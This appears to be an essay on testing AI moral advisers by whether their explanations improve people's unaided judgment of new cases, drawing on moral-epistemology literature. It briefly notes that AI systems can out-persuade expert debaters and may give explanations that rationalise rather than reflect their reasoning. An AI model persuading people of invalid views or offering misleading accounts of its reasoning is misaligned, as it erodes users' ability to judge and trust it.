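# Whether AI moral explanations make people better judges of new cases

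## Judging a moral adviser by what its pupils can do

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, increasingly serve as moral advisers. Some future system, or perhaps a present one, may judge moral questions better than people do, but it is hard to see how anyone would find out. Spectators can see that a chess engine has won even if they could never have found the winning move, and anyone can check a forecast of rain against the weather. Ethics has no agreed set of correct answers, so a good moral judge cannot build a comparable track record.

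One proposal is to test an AI moral adviser by having it explain its views on some cases to a group of people, then checking whether they have become better at judging new cases without its help. Improvement would be some evidence that the AI understood something they didn't. The idea has old precedents and some obvious flaws, and it requires a definition of "better".

### The credentials problem

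Most people who rely on experts could not do the expert's job, but in many fields they can judge the results. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen notes that a mechanic's customer can tell that the car now starts without knowing anything about engines, and that anyone can test a supposed axe-thrower by handing over an axe and pointing at a target. A field without such results can sometimes be judged through its connection to another field. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field that can't be checked in either way a "cognitive island", where only an expert can identify the experts, and morality is one of the most likely examples.

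In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi named this difficulty the credentials problem and argued from it that moral experts are no use to the people who need them. As Nguyen reconstructs the argument, Cholbi grants that moral experts may exist and may recognise one another, but a person who needs moral advice cannot reliably tell good advice from bad. Examining the reasoning behind the advice does not help, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes the same skill that the person lacks, and anyone who had that skill would not need the adviser.

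Sarah McGrath raised a related worry in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes her point that experts are easiest to identify where there is an "independent check", one free of serious controversy, and that morality offers none. An optician's exam is such a check for eyesight. McGrath is asking for more than Cholbi, whose question, as Nguyen notes, is how one person in need of advice could find a good adviser. McGrath's check would have to satisfy people who disagree with each other, so that they could use it to settle who the experts are.

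Cholbi's version is probably too strong, because it divides people into experts and complete novices, and hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. Nguyen describes a person who knows he is clumsy about race and trusts a friend on that subject because the friend has proved reliable on matters he can check. In another of Nguyen's cases, about art rather than ethics, a friend named Xiu points out details in artworks that the narrator had missed, and he then sees for himself that they matter. Nguyen counts Xiu's ability to improve the narrator's perception as a reason to consider her the greater expert, which comes close to judging a teacher by the pupil. But the narrator himself decides whether his perception has improved, and Nguyen sees the danger in that. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who uses his own moral judgment to pick a moral adviser will probably pick one who makes him worse.

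The usual ways of scoring an AI's ethics have the same problem. According to Snoswell and colleagues, existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgments. On such a test, a model that judged better than people would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. MoReBench, a more elaborate dataset, uses rubrics written by people to grade models' reasoning on 1,000 cases, and frontier models did poorly on it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reworks the data and finds that models come much closer to the human rubrics when they are asked to write a rubric, as the humans were. The paper attributes the remaining differences to the large number of considerations that bear on most moral problems, and to places where the rubric writers strayed from their instructions. That may well be right, but a model's distance from a human rubric cannot show whether the model or the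 rubric is mistaken.

Other proposals also try to get round the missing answer key. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes the researcher Carl Shulman's proposal to build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that one on the rest. As in the particle-physics example, success in a checkable field is used as evidence of reliability in an uncheckable one. This works only if the habits that succeed in forecasting and mathematics also succeed in ethics, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions. The same essay suggests that philosophers could grade AIs somewhat more able than themselves, and those AIs could grade the next generation. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. That seems true up to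 a point, but a grader who admires the wrong thing will pass the error on to later generations. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that debate between AI systems also has trouble in contested domains, because it needs a ground truth to validate its answers.

Lackey's own answer is closer to teaching. She rejects the view that an expert's word should replace the listener's own reasons, and treats experts as advisers whose testimony the listener weighs with everything else. An adviser has to explain and answer questions. Lackey counts the ability to improve understanding among the marks of an expert, and a listener who cannot tell which of two advisers is right may still be able to tell which one makes the matter clearer. This is much better than having nothing to go on, but people can feel that they understand more when they don't. The test that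 follows keeps Lackey's criterion but measures the listener's understanding instead of relying on the listener's impression of it.

### How the test works

A *verdict* is a judgment that a particular act is right, wrong, permitted or required, such as "she should not have cancelled." An *explanation* is the reasons someone offers for a verdict, which here might include "he had turned down other help because she promised to come." An *unseen case* is one that the learner has not discussed with the AI and for which the learner does not know the AI's verdict. An *unaided judgment* is a verdict that a person reaches without consulting an AI or its answers.

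The proposal, which may go by the name of the teaching-transfer test, runs like this. Experimenters recruit people of the kind whose judgment the AI supposedly surpasses, and assign them to groups at random. Everyone first judges a batch of cases alone. The explanation group then works through some teaching cases with the AI and receives its verdicts along with its explanations. A verdict-only group sees the same cases and the same verdicts, with no reasons attached, and a control group gets neither. Next the experimenters take away the AI and any record of what it wrote, and everyone judges a batch of unseen cases. A *yardstick*, meaning whatever standard the experimenters use to score verdicts as better or worse, turns the answers into marks. The result of interest is the *transfer gain*:

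transfer gain = (rise in the explanation group's score) − (rise in a comparison group's score)

If, for example, the explanation group improves from 60 to 72 per cent and the verdict-only group from 60 to 65, the transfer gain over the verdict-only group is 12 − 5 = 7 points. Subtracting the verdict-only group's gain matters because people may improve through practice or pick up a pattern from the verdicts alone.

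It also matters to test people without the AI. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that people who get only instructions from an artificial moral adviser will fall back to where they started once they lose access to it. They compare telling a friend that it is raining, which leaves the friend relying on the speaker's word, with pointing at the window. A bare verdict is like telling the friend, while an explanation is supposed to be more like pointing at the window. Testing people alone is a way to find out whether they have learned to see the reasons for themselves.

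Insisting on explanations also fits what people want from a moral expert. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that people seek out an expert when they can't resolve a new kind of case or a clash between their own intuitions, and that their uncertainty about what to do often reflects uncertainty about why. He concludes that the expert must supply moral theory. One can agree that a useful reason applies beyond the case that prompted it without accepting that conclusion.

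In an invented example, an AI discusses several broken promises with its pupils. Tom had promised to help a friend move house, but cancelled that morning because someone offered him a concert ticket. The AI judges that Tom acted wrongly, and explains that the friend had turned down other help because of his promise and that Tom never asked to be released from it. Amina missed lunch with a colleague because she was driving an injured cyclist to hospital. The AI judges that she did nothing wrong, because the cyclist's need was far more serious than the lunch and nobody else was there to help, though she owed the colleague a message as soon as she could send one. Ravi backed out of buying a car when he learned that the seller had lied to him about its condition. The AI judges that he was free to do so, because the seller had obtained his promise by deceit.

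The pupils then judge new cases alone. In one, Lena has promised to drive a friend to an exam. On the way she stops at a road accident that an ambulance crew already has under control, stays to see if she can be useful, and the friend misses the exam. A pupil who learned from Amina's case only the rule that accidents excuse broken promises will excuse Lena. A pupil who understood the reason will notice that the friend needed Lena and the ambulance crew did not. In a harder case, Daniel promised his dying father that he would keep the family shop open. The shop is now using up the money for his children's schooling, and the one person who could release him from the promise is dead. Careful people will disagree about Daniel, though they will mostly agree about Lena. If they also disagree about how to mark the pupils' answers, the test cannot provide the uncontroversial check that McGrath found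 missing, at least for cases like Daniel's.

A clear transfer gain would count in the AI's favour. It would mean the explanations gave pupils something that they lacked, that the verdicts alone did not supply, and that helped with cases the AI never discussed with them. It would not show that the AI judges better than people do, because a decent schoolteacher might produce the same gain. To support that claim, the AI's pupils would at least have to outperform the pupils of good human teachers. A fall in the explanation group's scores would count against the AI, and more heavily if the verdict-only group's scores held steady, since the reasons would then seem to be the cause. A flat result is harder to interpret. The AI's reasons may be poor, but it may also have explained good reasons badly, or the pupils may have known them already.

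### Approval, persuasion and repetition

Asking people whether they like an AI's moral explanations is easier than testing them on new cases, but it does not show whether their judgment has improved. AI already does well on approval, and Dillion, Mondal and colleagues found in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025) that it rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived expertise. People may like an explanation that flatters their existing views even if it does not change how they judge the next case.

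A change of mind shows that an explanation had an effect, but not whether it improved the person's judgment. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* cites evidence that frontier systems are now more persuasive in live exchange than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to win, and warns that this could make invalid justifications hard to spot. If a system can persuade people of a false view about as easily as a true one, its success in persuading them is very weak evidence that the view is true.

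In Plato's *Gorgias*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates distinguishes persuasion that produces knowledge from persuasion that produces only belief. The orator Gorgias agrees that oratory in the law courts produces only belief, and Socrates adds that a speaker could hardly teach a crowd about such weighty matters in so short a time. Gorgias also boasts of visiting the sick with his brother, a doctor, and persuading patients to accept treatment they had refused from the doctor. The patients may have benefited, but they knew no more medicine than before and would have needed him or his brother again at the next illness.

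A pupil who can repeat an explanation may still not understand it. Many school examinations reward this kind of recall, and it does show that the pupil was listening. But a pupil may recite word for word that Tom's friend had relied on him, and then excuse Lena. Moral understanding takes more than recall, because it means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to handle similar cases alone. Unseen cases expose pupils who can only recite, but they less easily expose a pupil who has become good at *imitation*, which means predicting what the AI would say about Lena without grasping why that answer would be right.

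### Older versions of the idea

The closest ancient forerunner is in Plato's *Laches* (1924 translation). Two fathers want advice on bringing up their sons, and Socrates proposes a way to vet the advisers. Each should name his own teachers or else point to people, Athenian or foreign, slave or free, who are generally agreed to owe their goodness to him. An adviser with no such people to show would be experimenting for the first time on his friends' children. Socrates is looking for better character rather than better verdicts, and he would accept public reputation as the measure, which no careful experimenter would now do. Later he sets this question aside and asks instead whether the advisers know what they mean to teach, which he expects to lead to the same conclusion.

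Aristotle says in the first book of the *Metaphysics* that being able to teach is a sign of knowledge. People with only experience know that a remedy helped Callias when he was ill, and that it helped Socrates. People who have mastered the art can teach it because they know why the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution. In the next chapter he adds that, in any branch of knowledge, people consider someone wiser if they are better able to teach the causes. The teaching-transfer test relies on nearly the same reasoning, since a pupil who understands a cause could apply it to new patients. But Aristotle also says that people with experience succeed more often in practice than people who have theory without experience, because a doctor has to cure a particular person, such as Callias. So by his account, the best teacher may not be the best person to handle a particular case.

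Socrates worries about the opposite mismatch in Plato's *Meno*. Aristeides was widely agreed to be a good man, and he gave his son Lysimachus the best training available in Athens, but the son turned out no better than anyone else. If Aristeides really was as good a judge as the Athenians believed, a disappointing pupil is weak evidence against the teacher's judgment.

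## Moral understanding and the ability to handle new cases

A pupil can memorise that Tom was wrong to cancel on his friend and that Amina was not wrong to miss lunch, but needs moral understanding to judge Lena's case without help. Philosophers disagree about what moral understanding consists of and whether one person can give it to another by talking. Their positions lead to different expectations about which pupils will improve on the teaching-transfer test and what kind of teaching they need.

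### Six abilities

Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. On her account, a person who understands why a moral claim is true accepts the claim, accepts the right reason for it, and can do six things with them. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, illustrates the account with the claim that plagiarism is wrong and the reason that it is a form of stealing. The person can:

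1. follow someone else's explanation of why plagiarism is wrong;
2. explain in her own words why it is wrong;
3. conclude that plagiarism is wrong, or probably wrong, from the information that it is a form of stealing;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar but different act from the reason that applies to that act;
5. give the right reason, stealing, when she hears only that plagiarism is wrong;
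6. give the right reason for a verdict on a similar but different act.

The fourth and sixth abilities concern new cases. Suppose a pupil who has studied plagiarism hears about a researcher who presented a colleague's unpublished idea as her own. If he learns that she took credit that belonged to the colleague and concludes that she acted wrongly, he uses the fourth ability. If he learns only that she acted wrongly and works out why, he uses the sixth. A pupil with a good memory could manage the other four by recalling the lesson on plagiarism, so a test of understanding has to focus on these two.

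Judging an unseen case requires slightly more than the fourth ability. Hills's learner is given the relevant reason and has to draw the conclusion, whereas a pupil judging Lena is given a story with an exam, an accident and an ambulance crew, and has to pick out the reason first. To test the sixth ability, experimenters would tell the pupil that Lena acted wrongly and ask why. A test that collects only verdicts doesn't include that question.

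Hills's definition also requires the claim to be true and the reason to be the right one. Nobody can understand why plagiarism is wrong if it isn't wrong, or if it is wrong for a reason other than the one they have in mind. New cases can sometimes reveal a faulty reason. A student who buys an essay from a willing writer and hands it in as her own has stolen nothing from the writer, yet most teachers would consider this much the same offence as plagiarism. A pupil who firmly believes that plagiarism is wrong because it is stealing will either excuse her or have to stretch the meaning of "stealing". Perhaps much of what makes plagiarism wrong is that it deceives the examiner, in which case the pupil's mistake comes from faithfully applying a poor explanation.

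### Following an explanation and applying it

Hills quotes an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism but bad at recognising them. He can pick out blatant cases, and when someone explains why a subtler case counts as sexist, he can sometimes see that it does. But he is poor at applying the word to the next subtle case. When women call some would-be members of his group sexist, he cannot see their reasons, or cannot see how those reasons support the charge. Jones concludes that he should take the women's word for it. That is sensible advice, and Peter will reach good verdicts while he can ask the women, but on his own he would do little better than before.

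So Peter has the first of Hills's abilities, at least some of the time, and lacks the fourth. A badly designed test could miss the difference. If the test cases were all blatant, he would get nearly full marks both before and after the teaching. If they were the subtle cases already explained to him, he might look like a successful pupil. Only subtle cases he has not met before would show that he lacks the fourth ability.

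Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, describe a person who knows from a trusted source that solidarity with fellow union members is a reason to strike now, but who does not grasp why it supports striking in the circumstances, given everything else at stake. The belief still rests on the source's authority. One sign of this, they argue, is that the person will be unable to decide correctly in similar but somewhat different cases and will have to go back to the source.

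They also warn that moral competence may be patchy. Someone experienced in applying justice to public life may not see how it applies within a family. If they are right, a pupil who studies broken promises and then does badly on cases about inheritance may still have understood promises well. The unseen cases have to differ enough from the teaching cases that pupils can't answer from memory, but a test in another area of life may measure something the AI never tried to teach.

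Some people have the opposite problem to Peter's. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa (2017) disputes Hills's emphasis on giving and following explanations. Croce quotes her example of Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to what matters in each situation. When pressed to explain, Julie may only shrug and say "it's just the right thing to do." She lacks the abilities on Hills's list that involve explaining, but Sliwa thinks it obvious that she has deep moral understanding. Croce finds the example compelling, and mentions Sliwa's contrasting case of moral philosophers who reason well about fairness yet regularly overlook inequality between men and women when it is in front of them.

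A test that scores verdicts is fairer to Julie than one that scores essays, and harder on the philosophers. This seems right if the aim is to find out whether people judge better. But a good score doesn't show how much the pupil could explain, and so how useful she would be as a teacher.

### Whether telling is enough

Hills accepts that one person can give another moral knowledge by telling them. She thinks understanding is different because it consists of abilities, which usually come from practice. Few people learn to swim or ride a bicycle by listening to an explanation. In one of her examples, which Sliwa examines at length, Mary has thought a great deal about eating meat and tells Eleanor that it is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel. The example assumes that Mary is right. Eleanor believes her, and so knows that eating meat is wrong and why. But she cannot say whether it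 is also wrong to eat animals that live in better conditions, or fish.

On Hills's view, then, pupils who read and accept an AI's explanations should do little better on unseen cases than if they had seen only its verdicts. Pupils who do some of the reasoning themselves, by arguing back or testing a reason on variations of the case, should gain more. Passive reading is therefore one more possible reason a study might find no improvement.

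This probably underrates what people can do with a general reason they have accepted on trust. Eleanor could condemn a farm she had never heard of if the description made its cruelty plain. She would struggle when she had to work out whether the reason applies, as with fish. So Hills's view gives a firmer prediction about harder new cases than about easy ones, and a few gains on the easy ones would not refute it.

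Sliwa agrees that Mary can answer questions that Eleanor cannot, but attributes the difference to how much each knows. In her view, a person understands why something is wrong when she knows enough about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context. She measures knowledge by the possibilities a person can tell apart. Mary knows that farming can be cruel by crowding animals into stalls, feeding them an unsuitable diet, separating them from their young or terrifying them at slaughter, and she knows which of these actually happen. Eleanor knows only that farming is cruel in some such way. Sliwa compares a doctor and a layperson who both hear that a friend died of small cell lung cancer. The doctor learns more from the same words because she can rule out other kinds of lung cancer that the layperson has never heard of.

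A single sentence from Mary will therefore not give Eleanor as much moral understanding as Mary has, but Sliwa thinks that many conversations over several weeks might. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, also holds that moral understanding is a kind of knowledge, and denies that grasping is a separate mental state that accompanies it. If these views are right, pupils should improve more on unseen cases when they receive more explanation and more detailed explanation, even if they mostly listen. Pupils who already know enough to take in the detail should also improve more than those who don't.

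Sliwa thinks pupils can gain moral understanding without drawing the moral conclusion themselves. Her character Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and cannot decide whether to say so. He sees the case for honesty and the risk to the friendship, but doesn't know how to weigh them. Someone whose judgment he trusts tells him the reasons for honesty are weightier, and Sliwa says Samir now understands why he should speak. Another character, Yasmin, remembers parts of a documentary about cruel farming and works out for herself that eating meat is wrong, but Sliwa thinks she knows too little to understand why it is wrong.

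Samir's case poses a problem for the teaching-transfer test. He may understand why he should be honest about the boyfriend, and still need to call his adviser next month when the same friend shows him a bad business plan. The test would record no improvement. Sliwa distinguishes understanding a particular moral matter from having the general capacity to reach such understanding, so she could reply that the test measures the general capacity, while the adviser helped with only one matter. On her view, a lack of improvement shows that the lesson did not transfer to new cases, but leaves open whether the pupils understood the cases in it.

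Sliwa also thinks that people can know more than they can put into words. Before the word "stalking" came into common use in the early 1990s, a victim might have known well how someone was wronging her but been unable to convey it fully. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* faults Hills for leaving out the importance of first-hand experience. If some moral understanding depends on experience, written explanations should help least with wrongs that pupils have never suffered or seen, however good the judgment behind the explanations.

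Croce doubts that more information is enough for understanding. Suppose Emily, an ethics scholar, tells a first-year student that plagiarism is wrong because it is stealing. She also explains how there can be theft when nobody takes a physical object, and lists every other reason anyone might give. The student may believe all of it and still not see how the reasons connect to the conclusion. Similarly, a patient can accept a doctor's account of how acid reflux worsens asthma without understanding it. Croce adds that it is hard to say how much knowledge understanding requires.

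But he also thinks Hills goes too far in the other direction. Drawing on earlier work by Kenneth Boyd, he divides understanding into information, which a speaker can supply, and grasping, which the listener has to do. Sometimes grasping only requires making sense of the words. If someone says she must leave Rome today because a dear friend is getting married in London tomorrow, almost anyone will understand why she must leave. Grasping a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes years of preparation. Other explanations fall in between and are easy for people with the right background. If Emily's student already has the ideas of stealing and of passing off another person's words, her one sentence may be enough. A young child who has no idea of intellectual property will learn at most that plagiarism is wrong because it is stealing.

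On Croce's view, the same one-sentence explanation could greatly help pupils who have the necessary concepts but have never connected them, yet might not help pupils who lack those concepts at all. An average over both groups would hide this difference, so experimenters would need to find out beforehand what each pupil already understands. Croce also stresses that a good speaker fits the explanation to the listener. A chatbot that can ask questions first would have an advantage over a printed page in doing this.

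Boyd (2019), in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, makes a similar case in more detail. He calls testimony cooperative when the listener's existing beliefs contribute significantly to explaining and justifying the new belief. Sarah, a small child, knows that it is wrong to hit her sister to win an argument, because it would hurt her sister. She has not thought about her brother's pain, and hits him to get a toy. Her mother tells her that hitting her brother is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Because Sarah's reasons apply equally to her brother, Boyd says that she comes to understand why she shouldn't hit him, and that her mother's words are the source of that understanding. In another example, Sascha believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures for pleasure, but orders cuttlefish in a restaurant. His sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't eat cuttlefish because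 they are really smart, and he can connect this new information to reasons he already has.

Boyd's view suggests that gains should be largest on cases close to what pupils already understand, and shrink as cases get further from it. In one of his examples, a sentence from her mother can't give Sarah an understanding of why she shouldn't lie to her brother, because her reasons for not hitting her sister are too remote from that case. In another, Sascha can't work out from his reasons about eating intelligent creatures why he should adopt a pet instead of buying one from a breeder. Boyd admits a grey area between close and distant cases, and a good set of unseen cases would probably cover some of it.

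Another objection to the cuttlefish example is that Audrey only supplied a fact about animals and Sascha did the moral thinking himself. Boyd answers that Audrey also made a moral claim, and chose her words to fit the reasons she knew Sascha had. That may be enough to save his account of testimony, but the objection still raises a problem for the test. Much of what Mary knows and Eleanor doesn't also consists of facts about farms. A pupil who learns from an AI how farmers keep pigs, or that cuttlefish are intelligent, may judge the next case better without getting better at weighing moral reasons. Experimenters could address this by stating all the relevant facts in every new case, or by giving a comparison group the same facts without the moral explanation.

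None of these philosophers ran an experiment, and each argues from invented characters whose abilities the philosopher stipulates. Studies with real pupils could test some of the disagreement. If pupils who only read long explanations did as well on hard new cases as pupils who had practised, that would favour Sliwa. If practice accounted for most of the difference in performance, that would favour Hills. If the result depended heavily on what pupils knew beforehand, that would favour Croce and Boyd, although it could also be consistent with Sliwa's view.

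### Second-hand and first-hand learning

In a later paper, *Moral testimony* (2019), Hills distinguishes two methods of teaching. In *transmission*, the learner accepts what the speaker says and gains second-hand knowledge, while in *propagation* the learner gains first-hand knowledge. Landes and colleagues draw the same distinction between *deference*, or believing a moral claim because someone else asserts it, and *inspiration*, or helping someone see for themselves, as when you point at the window instead of saying that it is raining. They say their choice of terms is only stylistic.

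Deference is useful because people can't check everything for themselves. Landes and colleagues give the example of who was the last emperor of Byzantium, which nobody alive can verify firsthand. But deference does little to help with the next question. A child who accepts on authority that she must not steal from a friend may have no idea what to do about other kinds of theft. The teaching-transfer test is designed to detect propagation, and its verdict-only group gives some indication of how well pupils can do with transmission. But the explanation group may also be deferring. Eleanor took both Mary's verdict and her reason on trust, and a pupil can do the same with an AI's verdict and explanation.

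Which kind of learning takes place depends a lot on the pupil's attitude, not just on the wording of the AI's advice. Landes and colleagues note that a question such as "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction, while a flat assertion can start a person thinking if she treats it as something to examine. Inspired learners do not base their belief on the speaker's authority, so even a speaker who knows nothing about the subject can sometimes inspire them. This makes it harder to infer the teacher's wisdom from the pupil's progress.

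To separate the two kinds of learning, experimenters could tell some pupils, after the lesson, about serious mistakes the AI had made elsewhere, and check whether their scores on unseen cases fell. Landes and colleagues observe that a person who finds out that an authority is a fraud has reason to doubt everything she learned from it. But Boyd describes a logic student who finds a proof after her professor suggests a method, and she would still have the proof if she later stopped trusting the professor. A fall in scores would therefore suggest that those pupils had been relying on the AI's word. It would not prove that they had failed to understand, at least by Boyd's standards, because he thinks that Sarah too would lose her understanding if she stopped trusting her mother about right and wrong. For this test, though, understanding that survives a loss of trust in the teacher is the more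 valuable kind.

### Explaining a wrong and deciding what to do

All these accounts deal mainly with understanding why an act is right or wrong. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, objects that a person can understand this very well and still lack another kind of moral understanding. He imagines a hedge fund manager who is considering buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising its price enormously. The manager agrees that this would be wrong and explains that he could not justify it to the patients, who could reasonably reject any principle that allowed predatory profits that harmed their health. But he does not regard this as a reason to hold back. He concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money, and raises the price.

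Dishaw counts the manager's failure as one of understanding as well as motivation, because he never concludes that he shouldn't raise the price. Dishaw compares him with a weak-willed manager who does reach that conclusion but raises the price anyway because the money is too hard to resist, which is a failure of motivation alone.

Another reply is that the manager can't really understand why the act is wrong, since he doesn't know what wrongness is. Dishaw thinks understanding doesn't require that much. For example, Alice can understand that Zoe became an ophthalmologist for the pay and the chance to help people, even if Alice doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors. A defender of Hills might say that giving people a reason not to act is much more central to wrongness than being a doctor is to Zoe's choice of career. Dishaw answers that the force of that reason still plays no part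 in explaining what made the price rise wrong.

However "understanding" is defined, the manager would get full marks on a test that asked only whether acts were wrong. He would fail a test that also asked what the person in each case should do, all things considered, provided he answered honestly. The weak-willed manager would pass both versions. Landes and colleagues count people as morally enhanced only if their motives improve, which no set of written verdicts can establish.

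Dishaw's other main example is relevant to pupils who get the verdict wrong. Anna, a journalist, is about to leave for a dangerous region. If she tells her family where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying, but to keep it from them she will have to lie. She thinks carefully and decides to lie. Dishaw stipulates that she ought to tell the truth. Since Anna has the verdict wrong, she cannot understand why telling the truth is right. But she has noticed what matters and treated each consideration as counting in the correct direction, so Dishaw says she has a good, though partial, understanding of the situation. He proposes that understanding how a consideration bears on what to do is a central part of moral understanding, and that a person can have it without reaching the right conclusion.

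Anna's colleague Xavier faces the same choice but gives no weight to his family's worry. Dishaw does not say what Xavier decides. If Xavier tells them the truth because he sees no reason not to, he will score higher than Anna on a test that marks only verdicts. Asking pupils which features of a case count for the act and which count against it would show that Anna understood more of the case than Xavier did.

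## Does good teaching show good judgment?

A high score on unseen cases is a fact about the pupils. To treat it as evidence about the AI that taught them, one needs an argument linking good judgment to good teaching. It has four premises:

1. A better moral judge responds to reasons that other people miss.
2. The judge can state those reasons.
3. A reason stated for one case carries over to other cases.
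4. People who take up the reason judge those other cases better.

Together, the premises imply that a better judge who tries to teach will usually produce a transfer gain. Inferring good judgment from a gain also requires showing that poor judges seldom produce one. Each premise has exceptions, as does this inference.

### Seeing what others miss

An AI could judge better than people without noticing anything they miss. Landes and colleagues describe several ordinary human failings. A person may give to a charity without finding out how it spends the money. She may favour a charity at home because its cause moves her, even though the money would do more good elsewhere. Or she may know she should give but spend the money on frivolous things. Only the first of these failings is a lack of information. Landes and colleagues also mention the computer scientist James Gips's suggestion that machines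 might reason better than people about morality because they are tireless, unemotional, impartial and consistent.

An AI with only those advantages would know only reasons that a conscientious schoolteacher also knows. It would apply them as carefully to its four-hundredth case as to its first, and as strictly to the user's friends as to strangers. Its explanations would contain nothing new to users, so their judgment might not improve, even though the AI judged better than they did.

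Pupils could pick up some of these advantages as habits, though they can't learn to be tireless. If an AI points out that a pupil excused her brother for something she condemned in a neighbour, she may catch herself the next time. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't visualise it, and a pupil can learn to ask how many people an act affects.

Skill at weighing reasons is harder to teach. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy explains that many people understand moral principles as *contributory*. For them, "don't break your promises" means that breaking a promise always counts against an act, but doesn't always settle whether the act is wrong. People who apply such principles still have to weigh the considerations on each side. An AI and its pupils could agree on every consideration in Daniel's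 case, from the promise to his dying father to the children's schooling, and the AI could still be better at judging which matters more. To teach that skill, it would have to convey a sense of proportion, probably by comparing many cases.

It is safer to use the broader premise that a better judge responds better to reasons, whether by noticing more of them, weighing them better or applying them more consistently. But this premise gives less assurance that a better judge has anything new to tell others.

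### Judges who cannot explain

People in many skilled occupations know more than they can put into words. According to the psychologists Lewicki, Czyzewska and Hill, in many fields the knowledge people can articulate is not enough to make them experts. Many researchers estimate that mastery takes a minimum of about ten years of active experience, in fields as different as chess, tennis, judging livestock and reading X-rays.

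Moral judgment may be similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes a perceptual model of moral knowledge, which the philosopher John McDowell helped develop. On this model, people acquire sensibilities through experience and upbringing, and can then just see what a situation calls for. Sliwa's inarticulate Julie fits this description well.

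Articulate experts can also explain badly. Educators speak of an "expert blind spot", which develops when people know a subject so well that they forget which steps a beginner needs. An experienced hospice nurse might tell a trainee to let the family talk first. She might not mention that she is listening for the relative who has not yet accepted that the patient is dying, because she no longer notices herself doing it. An AI's written explanation also need not match the process that produced its verdict, so pupils might study a rationalisation and never learn the better reasons.

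But a person who can't supply a rule or a definition may still have a lot to say. In *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, Nate Jackson (2016) quotes Dancy's view that people justify a choice by describing how they see the situation, "starting in the right place" and showing how its important features fit together. Dancy thinks of this as telling a story. Someone who sees that a joke at an office party was cruel may have no theory of cruelty, but she can point out that the new clerk laughed a second late, that he had asked his colleagues not to mention his stammer, and that his manager was watching. A listener could learn from this what to notice at the next party.

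Jackson thinks people acquire this kind of perception largely by doing things together. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, he argues that habits determine what stands out to a person, much as walking or using a wheelchair affects which places a person can easily reach. His daughter took part in a church project in which children raised money to buy livestock for families in need. Adults helped the children work out what the families needed, which animals might provide it, and how to raise the money. Jackson thinks such projects form a habit of charity, partly because the other people involved confirm or dispute each child's view of the situation.

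Like Hills's view, this favours an AI that lets pupils describe cases and responds to their descriptions. An AI that could not explain its reasons might also teach by example, showing pupils a hundred well-chosen cases with its verdicts until they picked up the pattern. This complicates the experiment, because the verdict-only group might improve as much as the group given explanations, and the transfer gain over the verdict-only group would then be zero. Experimenters would have to compare both groups with the untaught control group to find out that the pupils had learned from the AI's judgment, if not from its explanations.

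### Insights beyond human concepts

An articulate AI might still fail to explain itself to people who lack the necessary concepts. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer discusses superintelligent AI, which is far more intelligent than people across the board. He thinks such a system would probably have options that no human could have dreamed of and that human concepts would fit awkwardly at best. Since no human can give an example of an idea beyond human understanding, he imagines people who have come to serve ants. In one story, the people are allowed to help only by telling the ants things. They eventually manage to convey where food and predators are, but when a fungus strikes, they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against it.

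If the ants judged these people by what the people could teach, they would rate them highly on food and poorly on disease, even though the people understand disease far better than the ants do.

Conitzer sees little ground for confidence that people could follow a superintelligent AI's reasons, even with enough effort and help. He considers the reply that humans are not in the position of ants, because such an AI might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as several generations could by working together. He finds it plausible that language and culture allow human understanding to keep growing, but the reply holds only if nothing important is permanently beyond that understanding. As a reason for doubt, he cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively a century after its development.

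The gap may be narrower in ethics. Moral reasons mostly concern things people already care about, such as pain, trust and fairness, and people can sometimes learn a concept they lack, as many did when the word "stalking" came into use. Even in chess, researchers have extracted ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. An AI with some insights that nobody could follow would probably have others that people could, just as a physicist whose research is far too hard for a child can still explain to the child why ice floats.

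Those simpler insights could be enough to produce a transfer gain, but that gain would not show that the AI's other insights are sound. An ant that had found food where the people said it would be might have some reason to trust them about the fungus too, but it would be taking their word for it. The gap between an AI's concepts and its pupils' also widens as the AI surpasses them. Finding no transfer gain is therefore weakest as evidence against the most advanced systems, which people would most want to check.

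### Whether a reason carries over

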